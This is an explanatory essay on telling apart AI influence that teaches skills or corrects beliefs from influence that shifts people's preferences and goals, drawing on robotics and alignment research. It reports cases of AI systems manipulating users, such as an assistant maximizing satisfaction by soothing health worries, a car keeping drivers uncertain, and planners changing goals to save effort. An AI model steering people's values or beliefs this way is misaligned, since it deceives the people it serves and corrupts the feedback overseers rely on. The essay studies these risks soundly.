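# Teaching a partner skills versus shifting their preferences and goals

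## The two kinds of influence and why they need telling apart

An AI agent that works with the same person over many sessions changes that person. Part of the change is learning, as the person gets better at a task or comes to hold more accurate beliefs about it. What the person wants can also change. Research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to) treats both as influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) defines an agent as having influenced someone when that person's later state of mind differs from what it would have been had the agent done nothing. This baseline usually changes over time too, since people pick up skills and lose interests without any AI involved.

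Teaching is influence that improves a person's skills or makes their beliefs more accurate. An agent induces a preference shift when it changes what a person wants or values.

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm with hand gestures and wants to drop an object into the farthest of several trays. The arm lags behind the hand, and the person has not allowed for this. A robot partner, software that mixes its own corrections into the person's commands, shares the controls. It can make the sessions go better in two ways. It can exaggerate the lag for a few seconds, so that the person notices it and learns to steer ahead of it. Or it can keep nudging the arm towards a nearer tray until the person stops caring about the far one. Either way, an onlooker sees fewer missed drops and a partner that interferes less and less. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built partners of this sort in *Towards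 Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, which taught real users and changed the goals of simulated ones.

### Beliefs, skills, preferences and goals

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs, which are about how things are, from preferences, which are about how they ought to be. It defines preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. Skill, which the paper calls capability, is what a person is able to do, and it shows in performance. A lesson can correct the operator's false belief that the arm has no lag, but it can't correct a wish for the far tray in quite the same way.

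The wish may rest on a false belief, though, so we need to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A person wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people keep a goal while changing the actions that serve it. If the operator picked the far tray only because it seemed to have room, learning that it is full will change their target but not their final goal. If reaching that far was itself the final goal, drifting towards the near tray means giving it up.

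Both kinds of influence can lead to the same behavior. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might corrupt the person's beliefs by convincing them that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or it might leave the facts alone and corrupt their value judgment, pressing them without their noticing to rank economic needs above the environment. The person supports the project in both cases.

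Six short examples, sorted by what changes:

| Example | What changes | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A chess lesson: a pupil learns to spot a fork two moves ahead | Skill | Teaching |
| A corrected map: a walker heads for a different bridge | A belief, and with it an instrumental goal; the walker still wants to get home | Teaching |
| A new taste in music: a listener comes to love opera | A preference | Preference shift |
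| A switch to an easier target: the operator settles for the near tray | An instrumental goal if any tray would do, a final goal if the far tray was the point | Depends on why the operator switched |
| A dropped ambition: an amateur no longer wants to write a novel | A final goal | Preference shift |
| A habit: someone opens an app on waking, without deciding to | Automatic motivation | Preference shift, on the broad definition |

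A dropped ambition counts as a change in preferences only if the person no longer wants the thing. An amateur writer who learns the true odds of publication and stops writing may still want to publish a novel just as much, in which case only a belief and a plan have changed.

Habits and passing states are hard to classify. Franklin and colleagues count habits as preferences because a habit moves a person towards something, but a smoker can have the habit and wish to be rid of it. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person who refuses breakfast right after eating breakfast has changed preferences in any interesting sense, and they would rather not count a pure change of belief as a preference change. They add that the methods AI developers use to learn what people want do not separate such changes from changes in preference,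 so anything that alters a person's evaluations, including hunger, affects the estimate. Teaching a skill can also change preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that people on average prefer what they find easy, so a good chess lesson may make the student like chess more.

### How an agent plans around a person's learning

To cause either change deliberately, the partner needs to predict how the person will respond. Tian and colleagues do this by treating the person's mind as part of the situation that the planner has to steer. Along with the arm's position, the planner keeps an estimate of the person's internal model, meaning the quantities in the person's head that matter for the task. These might be beliefs about how the arm moves, or the tray the person is aiming for. The planner also needs a rule for how the internal model changes, so that it can predict what the person will believe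 or want a moment later, given what they have just done and seen.

Nobody knows the true learning rule, so the researchers estimated one from recordings of people who were still getting used to the arm. They assumed that people steer roughly as well as their current beliefs and goals allow, then searched for the rule that made the recorded commands most probable. With this rule, the planner can predict where the arm will end up and what the person will have learned after each correction it might make.

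The partner chooses between corrections by reward, a number that a reward function assigns to each outcome. Its horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it adds up before choosing. Suppose a lesson that exaggerates the lag lowers the reward by 3 points in the first minute of a session and raises it by 1 point in each later minute. Over a three-minute horizon, the lesson changes the total reward by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so the partner skips it. Over ten minutes, the change is −3 + 9 = 6, so the partner teaches.

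If a minute of nudging towards the near tray replaces the lesson and the numbers stay the same, the partner nudges for the same reason it taught. The calculation is the same for correcting a belief and replacing a goal unless someone writes the difference into the reward function.

### Why satisfaction stops being evidence

Teaching helps a person get what they already want, so their own judgment afterwards is decent evidence of whether the agent helped. They are judging by the same standard they had before they met the agent. A preference shift replaces that standard, and the person then judges the outcome by the new one.

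Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a woman called Alice. For the sake of her health, she tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than steady encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but satisfied. "Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did, though "initial Alice" might have found it horrifying.

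Suppose the robot arm's operator judges a session by how many drops out of ten land in the tray they want. At the start they want the far tray and hit it four times. With a partner that teaches, they hit it eight times, so their satisfaction rises by four. If the partner instead shifts their goal, they come to want the near tray and hit it nine times, never trying for the far one, and their satisfaction rises by five.

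Write $o_0$ and $o_1$ for what happens before and after the influence, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the person's standard before and after. The rise in satisfaction splits in two:

$$R_1(o_1) - R_0(o_0) = [R_0(o_1) - R_0(o_0)] + [R_1(o_1) - R_0(o_1)]$$

The left-hand bracket is help, measured by the standard the person started with. The right-hand bracket is whatever the change of standard adds. For the teaching partner the sum is 4 + 0. For the other partner it is −4 + 9. A satisfaction survey picks up only the total, and here the total is higher for the partner that did worse by the operator's original aim. (Even this is generous to the survey, because it assumes that a nine means the same thing to the person before and after the change.)

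The operator may be better off with the near tray, so high satisfaction is not in itself a sign of harm. But once the agent has helped shape the standard the operator judges by, satisfaction alone can't show whether the operator is better off. That takes other evidence, such as how well the operator steers with the agent switched off, or whether the far tray would have lost its appeal anyway.

Approval data from a real chatbot are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues examined users' ratings of their conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. So did conversations in which the user had visibly taken on a false belief. This failure differs from Alice's, since a misled user can keep their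 old standard and misjudge how well things are going by it. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Ratings were below average where there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, so approval does reflect some harms, namely those the user has noticed.

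It can also miss real help. The people Tian and colleagues taught to steer the arm improved measurably but did not report feeling any better at it.

### Good preference shifts and bad teaching

Influence that shifts someone's preferences, rather than teaching them skills, can still be good. A friend's enthusiasm can get someone to care about birds or their neighbors. People go to therapy partly to change what they want, and Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have therapy chatbots and educational assistants. Kanwal and Tran trace the deliberate shaping of desire from Aristotle, who thought moral education should train what people want through habituation, to public health campaigns against smoking.

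An agent that prevented people's preferences from changing would also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which every person has an assistant that keeps a running record of their values. At each step, the assistant moves the user's values part of the way back towards that record. Because the record lags behind the user's current values, a strong pull keeps people close to their earlier values while the world around them changes. They call this value lock-in. They assumed this pull rather than measuring it, but the worry requires little more than a persuasive assistant that is slightly out of date. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the ethics of AI design, accordingly says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor hinder legitimate change.

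Teaching can go wrong even when every lesson is accurate. Suppose the arm lags because one of its motors is faulty, and the owner would rather not pay for a repair. A partner that trains the operator to compensate for the fault improves a real skill, but mostly for the owner's benefit, and the operator may have no use for it on any other machine. Losing a skill is also not always a concern. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

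"Preference shift" must therefore describe what happened without judging whether it was acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that judgments about a change should consider both what people want their preferences to be and how they want them to be formed. The operator might be content to lose interest in the far tray after trying both, but object strongly to losing it because the partner had made the arm sluggish in that direction.

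Two criteria seem like natural candidates for telling the two kinds of influence apart. Reversibility is how fully the person can undo an effect after the influence stops, and how hard it is to do so. For example, does the operator go back to the far tray when left alone with the arm? Later endorsement is whether the person, after changing, approves of having changed in that way. For example, is the operator glad of what the partner did after being told about it?

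## How one planning method can teach or change goals

Both criteria apply only after a person has changed. The planner that Tian and colleagues built shows how a partner causes the change, and why the same method can either teach a person or give them a new goal.

### The internal model as a changing quantity

Write $x$ for the physical situation (where the arm and the objects are), $u_H$ for the operator's command and $u_R$ for the partner's correction. The operator's internal model is a list of numbers, $\theta_H$. The assumption that people steer almost as well as their internal model allows, which lets the planner infer these numbers from the commands, takes this form:

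$$P(u_H \mid x; \theta_H) \propto e^{Q_H(x, u_H; \theta_H)}$$

Here $Q_H$ is the total reward the operator would expect from giving this command and steering as well as possible afterwards, if everything were as $\theta_H$ describes. A command whose $Q_H$ is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. On this assumption, consistent mistakes are evidence about the operator's mind. For example, someone who keeps overshooting probably believes that the arm stops sooner than it does.

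The model simplifies people in two other ways. The operator reacts to where the arm is, without considering what the partner might do next. The operator also steers as if their current internal model were correct, and never tries something just to see what happens.

The internal model then changes with experience:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t})$$

What the operator has in mind next depends on what they had in mind at the start and on everything they have seen and done since. Cognitive scientists have proposed several forms for the learning rule $f_L$, but people don't follow any of them exactly. Tian and colleagues therefore fitted a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to the recorded commands.

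Doing this exactly is hopeless, because the operator in effect follows a new plan every time $\theta_H$ moves. The researchers got around this by treating the arm's motion as linear and the operator's reward as quadratic, a case for which control theory supplies the best command directly:

$$x^{t+1} = A x^t + B u_H^t \qquad\qquad r_H = -x^\top Q x - u_H^\top R u_H$$

$A$ and $B$ describe how the arm moves. $Q$ sets how much the operator minds being away from the target, and $R$ how much they mind effort. Depending on which of these the researchers let vary, $\theta_H$ can stand for quite different things:

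| What $\theta_H$ stands for | Where it enters | Experiment | What the planner treats as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about physics | $A$ and $B$ | An arm that lags in one direction | How the arm actually moves |
| Reward weights | $Q$ and $R$ | Reaching for a cup | The weights the designers chose |
| A goal | The target position, with $x - \theta_H$ in place of $x$ | Choosing among trays | The tray the designers chose |

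The planner treats every row the same way, planning over the pair $(x, \theta_H)$ whatever $\theta_H$ stands for. The arm executes a blend of the two commands, $u = \alpha u_R + (1-\alpha) u_H$, with $\alpha = 1/2$ in all the experiments.

### Teaching people how the arm moves

In the teaching experiments the partner's reward was

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

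where $\theta^*$ is the truth about the machine. The first term penalizes the gap between the operator's beliefs and the truth, and the second penalizes overriding the operator. Nothing in the formula rewards getting the arm to its targets, so the planner gains nothing by doing the task for the person.

Tian and colleagues first tried this on simulated people learning either to steer the lagging arm or to keep a spacecraft upright in a landing game without knowing how strongly its engines tilt it. Some simulated learners adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, while others ignored small surprises. For both tasks and both kinds of learner, beliefs became accurate faster with the teaching partner than with solitary practice or random corrections, and about as fast as with a planner that had the true learning rule. The partner also stopped intervening once the beliefs were good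 enough, except when it was teaching the arm to the learner that ignored small surprises. That learner learned nothing from gentle corrections, so the partner had to keep intervening.

In the study with real people, the learning rule came from recordings of 12 participants who steered the arm unaided. Another 10 tested the teaching partner. They used hand gestures in front of a webcam to guide the arm around four targets in a diamond, while software made the arm lag in one of two directions. Each person experienced one lag with the partner and the other without it, in varying order, and made three attempts of about a minute in each condition. Because a person's internal model can't be observed directly, the researchers measured how far each command was from the best command under the arm's true physics.

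Testers gave commands closer to the best ones when working with the teaching partner, and the difference was statistically significant (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). However, all 10 testers had technical backgrounds, and the partner was still blending in its corrections during the measured sessions, so the results don't show how well anyone would have steered alone afterwards.

The partner taught by exaggerating the arm's bias. For the first part of a session, the arm lagged more than it otherwise would have, and people corrected for the lag sooner. The planner chose this misleading sample of the arm's behaviour because it moved people's beliefs towards the truth fastest. This is teaching because $\theta^*$ is set to the true value. If someone entered a false value, the same planner would search for the experiences that instil the false belief fastest.

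### Changing what people aim for

In the other two experiments, which Tian and colleagues ran only on simulated people, the operator understands the arm perfectly and $\theta_H$ describes what they want. In one, the operator wants to put an object in one of three trays. The robot's sensors have detected that only one tray has enough room, but the operator hasn't noticed. In the other, the operator likes to move the gripper straight to a cup, but grasps tend to fail that way, and coming down from directly above works better.

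For the trays, the partner's reward was

$$r_R = -(x - \theta^*)^\top Q\,(x - \theta^*) - u^\top R u - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

with $\theta^*$ now standing for the tray with room. The partner loses reward when the arm is far from that tray, when it moves with more effort, and when it overrides the operator. The operator's goal $\theta_H$ does not appear. Nobody asked the planner to change anyone's mind, and it did so because that saved effort later.

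An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a session has ten steps. Pulling against the operator loses 2 points a step, or 20 in all. Giving way loses 1.5 a step in missed targets, or 15 in all. Pulling hard loses 4 a step, but only for three steps, because by then the operator has adopted the new goal, so the total is 12. A planner that treats the operator's goal as fixed compares only the first two options, so it gives way. It would find the third if it included the learning rule.

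In the simulations, a comparison partner that assumed fixed goals struggled with the operator for a while, then passed their commands through unchanged. The partner that planned with the learning rule intervened more at the beginning and less later, and the task went better by the designers' standard.

The researchers wrote the simulated people's learning rules themselves, so the result shows how the planner treats someone whose goals change in this way, but not whether real people's goals do. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested a similar situation with real people. The robot guided participants towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference, and gave way to those who would not adapt. The teams did better than when the robot always followed the participants' preferences, and trust in the robot stayed high. But participants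 could have performed well and trusted the robot whether they came to prefer its strategy or only went along with it.

### A new goal or a corrected belief?

The operator in the tray story presumably wants the object in a tray that has room for it, and aimed for a full one only because they hadn't noticed it was full. So an instrumental goal changed, and the partner taught the operator something. Tian and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that the operator's reward could be seen as static, with only the subgoals changing. They add that robots will often fail to represent that hierarchy.

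A different story would show a change of final goal. Suppose all three trays have room, the operator knows it, and they want the left one for its own sake, perhaps because it was their grandmother's. The partner could not tell them anything new about the trays, so if a few minutes of tugging made them want the right-hand tray instead, the partner would have replaced a final goal. In the original story, a sign reading "full" would have changed the operator's choice just as the partner did, and emptying the tray would change it back.

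The cup is a harder case. Suppose the straight path takes 4 seconds and fails half the time, while the path from above takes 6 seconds and always works. Getting the cup by the straight path then takes 8 seconds on average. The same reward weights could describe someone who only wants the cup quickly and someone who likes the direct movement. The first person will switch once they know the average times. The second may know them and still prefer the straight path despite the failures, and getting that person to stop liking the direct movement would be a preference shift.

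There is also a gap between the tray story and the simulation. One of the simulated operators holds probabilities over the possible goals and updates them after each movement:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta_H) \propto P(u^t \mid x^t, \theta_H)\; b^t(\theta_H)$$

Here $u^t$ is the command the arm executed, half of which came from the partner. Suppose the operator starts with a weight of 80% on the left tray and 20% on the right, and the arm makes a movement that is three times as likely from someone aiming right as from someone aiming left. The weight on the right tray rises to 43%, and after a second such movement to 69%. The operator never learns that the left tray is full. The update would be the same if every tray were empty and the designers had picked the right one by mistake.

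On a charitable reading, the operator takes the partner's pull as a hint from someone who has seen more of the table, and the probabilities are beliefs about which tray is best. The change then counts as teaching only if the hint is right. But the operator may instead be drifting towards wherever the arm tends to go. The equation fits both readings, and the story about full trays makes the first seem natural.

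Tian and colleagues plot "internal model error" in both sets of experiments. For the lagging arm, this is the distance between how the operator believes the arm moves and how it actually moves, which is an error regardless of what anyone wants. For the trays, it is the distance between the operator's goal and the one the designers gave the robot. Calling that an error presupposes that the designers are right, and the researchers say they assume the robot knows best.

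The commands alone don't determine what $\theta_H$ represents either. An operator who always steers a little to the left of a tray may believe that the arm drifts to the right, or may want to drop the object on the left. The habit would count as a belief about physics in the teaching experiments, which assume that the operator's objective is known, but as a goal in the tray experiments, where the physics is known. Tian and colleagues also warn about people who are not close to optimal, such as those who plan only a moment ahead. The network will distort its learning rule to fit their behavior, and the partner may then influence them in unintended ways.

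### Influence without an internal model

A planner doesn't need to represent beliefs or goals to change someone's behavior. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that compresses each round of play into eight numbers, called the other player's latent strategy. One neural network computes the numbers from the previous round, and another uses them to predict what will happen in the next. Training makes the numbers useful for prediction without tying any of them to a belief or goal. The agent maximizes its reward over many rounds, so it learns to steer the other player toward strategies that increase that reward.

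Xie and colleagues tested this on air hockey between two robot arms. The shooter aimed away from wherever the last block was, and the blocker earned a bonus for blocks on the left. In the last 100 rounds, the blocker stopped 91% of shots and drew 41% of them to the left. When it considered only the current round, the shots stayed evenly spread. Against a human expert, they reported only this second version, which blocked 29 of 40 shots. The policy that influenced the shooter blocked with the edges of its paddle and was too brittle for human opponents.

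The robot shooter learned nothing, and its goals did not change. It followed the same rule throughout, and the blocker exploited that rule. Tian and colleagues grant that such methods capture a person's internal model implicitly, but they argue that an agent needs an explicit version of that model to teach the person the correct one. That seems right for beliefs, since an agent can hardly earn reward for making a belief accurate if it has no separate estimate of that belief.

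In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents that influenced real people in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. The agents learned from recordings of pairs of people playing the game, without any trial and error on people. None of the recordings contained the influence that the agents later exerted, but some showed a player leaving a plate on a counter, and others showed a player picking up a nearby plate. By combining these pieces, an agent learned that leaving a plate near its partner would get the partner to serve the soup. In one game, the human player put down an onion to serve the soup.

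In a second set of games, soup made only with tomatoes earned double. An agent that also estimated its partner's latent strategy learned to block the way to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. It scored better with the 10 human players than agents that made no such estimate. All the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, so the advantage must have come from the people changing their behavior.

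It is much less clear what changed in the players' minds. A player who gives up on onions may have worked out that tomatoes earn a higher reward, may expect to find the way blocked, or may have formed a habit. Hong and colleagues describe a latent strategy as whatever determines the partner's current behavior, such as a goal or a plan, so any of these would fit. They also warn that an agent with the wrong objective could get people to "improve" in the wrong direction.

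### More recent methods

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that this kind of influence can wear off. A simulated self-driving car cut in front of each person in 36 encounters to slow them down. By the end, the 45 online participants yielded less often, and the 10 who drove in person got further along the road. Sagheb and colleagues therefore add a second hidden quantity for how people's way of responding changes over the long run. This matters for Tian and colleagues' planner too, because its learning rule came from brief first encounters with the arm.

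Like the earlier frameworks, theirs does not specify what changes in the person. The latent strategy may be the person's willingness to adapt, way of doing the task or reward function, and they place Carroll and colleagues' model of changing reward functions in the same family. They count behavior as influential only if the person acts differently and the robot earns more reward as a result, so teaching that benefits only the person does not count.

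Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, separate a driver's slowly changing belief about whether a self-driving car will give way from the weight the driver currently puts on making progress versus avoiding a collision. This weight looks like a preference, but in this model it follows from the belief, so a driver who expects the car to yield drives more aggressively. Mun and colleagues also found that drivers' actions alone were not enough to recover both quantities, so their estimates also rely on assumptions about how the two are linked.

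An agent that represents a belief separately will not necessarily make it more accurate. The car's influence mode acts on the driver's beliefs, but it does nearly the opposite of teaching. It aims to keep the driver unsure of what the car will do, since uncertain drivers tend to hold back. Thirty people each drove 20 merges against three versions of the car. On a seven-point scale, their median trust was 5 for the predictable version and 2 for the one that always sought influence. A version that switched between the two modes scored 3 and held drivers back about as well as the one that always sought influence.

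Other methods assume that the person's goal stays fixed. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot steer a cook towards moments when different recipes call for different next steps, so that the cook's next step reveals which recipe they are following. The robot's model assumes that the cook never switches recipes. If the steering did lead the cook to switch, the robot would treat this as evidence of what the cook had wanted all along. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, train people to express their preferences in a form that AI training methods can interpret more easily, and state that they do not seek to alter the reward function behind those preferences.

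On the teaching side, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, object to the linear and quadratic assumptions in earlier models of human learning and do without an explicit model of the learner. Building on *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), which used shared control to estimate which parts of a task a person is readiest to learn, they score each situation by how much assistance helps there:

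$$\text{learnability}(s) = E[\text{reward from } s \text{ with help}] - E[\text{reward from } s \text{ without help}]$$

Situations score low if the learner has already mastered them or if they are too hard even with help. The partner steers the learner towards situations that score high, while still trying to get the task done. The method needs an expert to supply the help and a measure of good performance, but it doesn't need an estimate of what the learner believes.

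In a simulated racing task, 30 students drove two laps alone, practiced for two and then drove two more alone. Those who practiced with this partner improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practiced with ordinary blended control. During practice, they had fewer than half as many collisions as students who practiced alone. The lap-time gains are better evidence of teaching than Tian and colleagues had, because they were measured with the partner off.

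But the students who practiced alone improved their lap times even more. Those with the partner did better at driving smoothly and following an expert's line, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the students who practiced alone may have fixated on lap time and neglected other parts of good driving. If so, the groups may have differed partly because they were trying to do different things. A student who drove a smoother lap could have become more skilled or come to care more about driving smoothly.

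## Finding out whether skill, belief or preference changed

Observing more laps would not have shown whether the racing students' skills or preferences had changed. People's behavior depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how bad this problem is. They call a person's complete pattern of behavior a policy, $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. It comes from a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases:

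$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer has to work back from $\pi$ to $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so more watching would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits. Take any $R$ at all, such as a deep hatred of the far tray, and pair it with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The pair reproduces the behavior exactly. (They call the proof trivial, and it is.)

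The theorem describes a person at one moment, but it also applies to change. Suppose someone's behavior goes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ after a month with an AI agent. An observer can hold the person's preferences fixed and use different planners for before and after, so that only skill has changed. Or the observer can use the same planner throughout, one that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function for each period then gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so that only preferences have changed. Both accounts fit every recorded action.

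The obvious reply is that these accounts are silly and that we should prefer the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. That usually works in science, where it stops people from drawing a wild curve through every data point. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$ itself. The silly pairs come close to that minimum, because they need only $\pi$ and a few more lines of code:

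| What the person wants | How they pursue it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They do what they do regardless |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they do | As badly as possible |

A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include judgments about which actions are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To say what those people wanted, we would need to know how much of each offer came from the irrelevant number, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. But $\pi$ contains neither that information nor the judgments about mistakes, which differ between cultures and in the same person from day to day.

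An account can also get a person's preferences backwards and still fit their behavior. If it reverses everything the person wants and also assumes they plan in the opposite way from how they should, the two reversals cancel out. For example, an operator who wants the far tray and steers fairly well gives the same commands as one who dreads the far tray and steers terribly. The second description is hardly any longer than the first.

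The argument has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language specifically to make the sensible account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible account is longer; they give arguments but no proof. I don't think either weakness helps an observer much in practice, though, because nobody has written down a language that would favor the right answer.

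*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that builds on the paper, compares the situation with two scientific theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data can favor one over the other, and either works for prediction. The choice matters a great deal when helping someone, because an assistant that adopted the reversed account would keep the operator away from the tray they want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an agent does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

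People still routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we could not have learned these from observation alone. Every test below relies on at least one such assumption.

### Separating reliability from preference

A common assumption, and the one built into Tian and colleagues' planner, is that people choose better options more often. For two options, A and B, it gives

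$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b d}}$$

where $d$ is how much more the person values A than B, and $b$ is their reliability, or how closely their choices follow their values. At $b = 0$ they are tossing a coin. At a very high $b$ they almost always take the option they value more.

Suppose a person picks A over B 62% of the time before working with an agent, which fits $b = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, and 88% of the time afterwards. They may have become four times as reliable with the same preference ($b = 4$, $d = 0.5$), or they may be equally reliable but now prefer A to B four times as strongly ($b = 1$, $d = 2$). Observing a thousand more choices between A and B would only give a more precise estimate of $b \times d$.

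A second task can separate the two explanations if we already know how much better one option is. If that difference is 1, the person who became more reliable now picks the better option 98% of the time, and the person whose preference grew picks it 73% of the time. Twenty trials are usually enough to tell them apart, because the first person has a 95% chance of picking the better option at least 19 times, and the second has less than a 2% chance.

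This works only if reliability carries over from one task to the other. An operator who has learned to judge depth through the robot's camera will choose more reliably among trays, but not among job offers. The formula also treats mistakes as random, so it would count a habit of steering left of the tray as a preference.

Higher reliability can't change which option a person picks more often. As long as $b$ is positive, the person picks A more than half the time if they value A more. A drop from 62% to 38% therefore means $d$ has changed sign, which could result from either a corrected belief or a new preference.

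Suppose the operator values an object in the far tray at 3 and in the near tray at 2, and believes there is always room in both. With $b = 1$, they aim for the far tray 73% of the time. Later this falls to 38%. They may have learned that the far tray is full half the time, which halves its expected value to 1.5. Or they may have lost interest in it, so that even a sure success there is worth only 1.5. Their choices are the same in both cases until someone empties the far tray and tells them that it will stay empty. They then go back to 73% if they had learned that the tray was often full, but stay at 38% if they had lost interest in it.

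A gain in skill can also reverse a choice if it changes what the person can get. An operator who misses the far tray half the time may avoid it until their aim improves. So although a reversal rules out a change in reliability alone, we still need to measure skill.

### A test procedure

Before the person meets the agent, evaluators should record what the person can do unaided, what they want, and why they want it. Someone who says they want "the far tray" may have that tray as a final goal or may be guessing that it has room, and after the interaction it may be too late to find out which. It also helps to ask beforehand whether they hope to develop any new preferences.

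After the sessions, researchers can switch the agent off and test the person alone. To measure skill, they can assign the person a tray, pay for accuracy and see how well the person steers. To measure preference, they can let the person choose among options that are equally easy for that person. Skill and preference changes are easy to confuse, because an operator who has switched to an easier tray will hit it more often without having become any better.

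The next step is to test transfer. Someone who has learned to handle lag should do better with a new target, and perhaps with a different laggy machine, but someone who has only come to favor the near tray should not.

The next test is to give the partner the facts that could explain the new choice, including what the agent did, and see whether the old choice returns. It's also worth giving the same facts to people who never met the agent. If they switch too, information is enough to explain the change.

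| Test without the agent | Skill improved | A belief about the options changed | A preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Performance improves | Little change | Little change |
| Assigned goal on a related task | Performance improves if the skill applies | Little change | Little change |
| Free choice among equally easy options | Same favorite, perhaps chosen more reliably | The favorite may change | The favorite may change |
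| Free choice after hearing the relevant facts | Little change | The choice follows the facts | The new choice remains |

The last row gives the weakest evidence. Someone may keep a new choice out of habit or because they don't believe what the experimenter tells them, and the experimenter may not know which fact matters.

Finally, take the same measurements at the same times from people who did not use the agent. Without them, there is no baseline.

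### How much people change on their own

A baseline is necessary because people's answers can change even without persuasion. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. Nobody tried to persuade the participants, but on average they changed their answers to the same comparison 6–20% of the time.

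Much of this could happen without any change in preferences. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, their answers on two occasions will differ 32% of the time. The formula above also predicts more flips when $d$ is close to zero, and Keswani and colleagues found more flips when a comparison involved more trade-offs or was harder for that participant.

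But noise of that kind should be the same after a day as after a week. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, the models agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, so people's answers were also drifting. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, which might reflect a considered view of what matters or just boredom after judging so many kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a considered change and ignore one caused by boredom, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't show which has happened.

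An agent's designers could easily think, wrongly, that they caused this change. If a fifth of users give a different answer after a month, about as many might have done so without the agent.

### Evidence about skill

Skill is the easiest of the three to test, and the results show that performance with the agent's help can be misleading. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor, instructed to protect learning by giving hints without revealing the answer. Practice grades rose by 48% with the ordinary version and by 127% with the tutor.

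Then the researchers took the AI away. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Students had improved by 127% with the tutor's help, but according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, without it they did no better than students who had practiced alone.

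Asking the students would not have revealed this, because those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. The people Tian and colleagues taught, by contrast, improved without feeling that they had.

Bastani and colleagues found that students used the ordinary version as a crutch, which suggests that they practiced the mathematics itself less. But the test scores don't rule out that students who had just lost a helpful tool also tried less hard, since taking the same exam doesn't make everyone equally motivated to do well.

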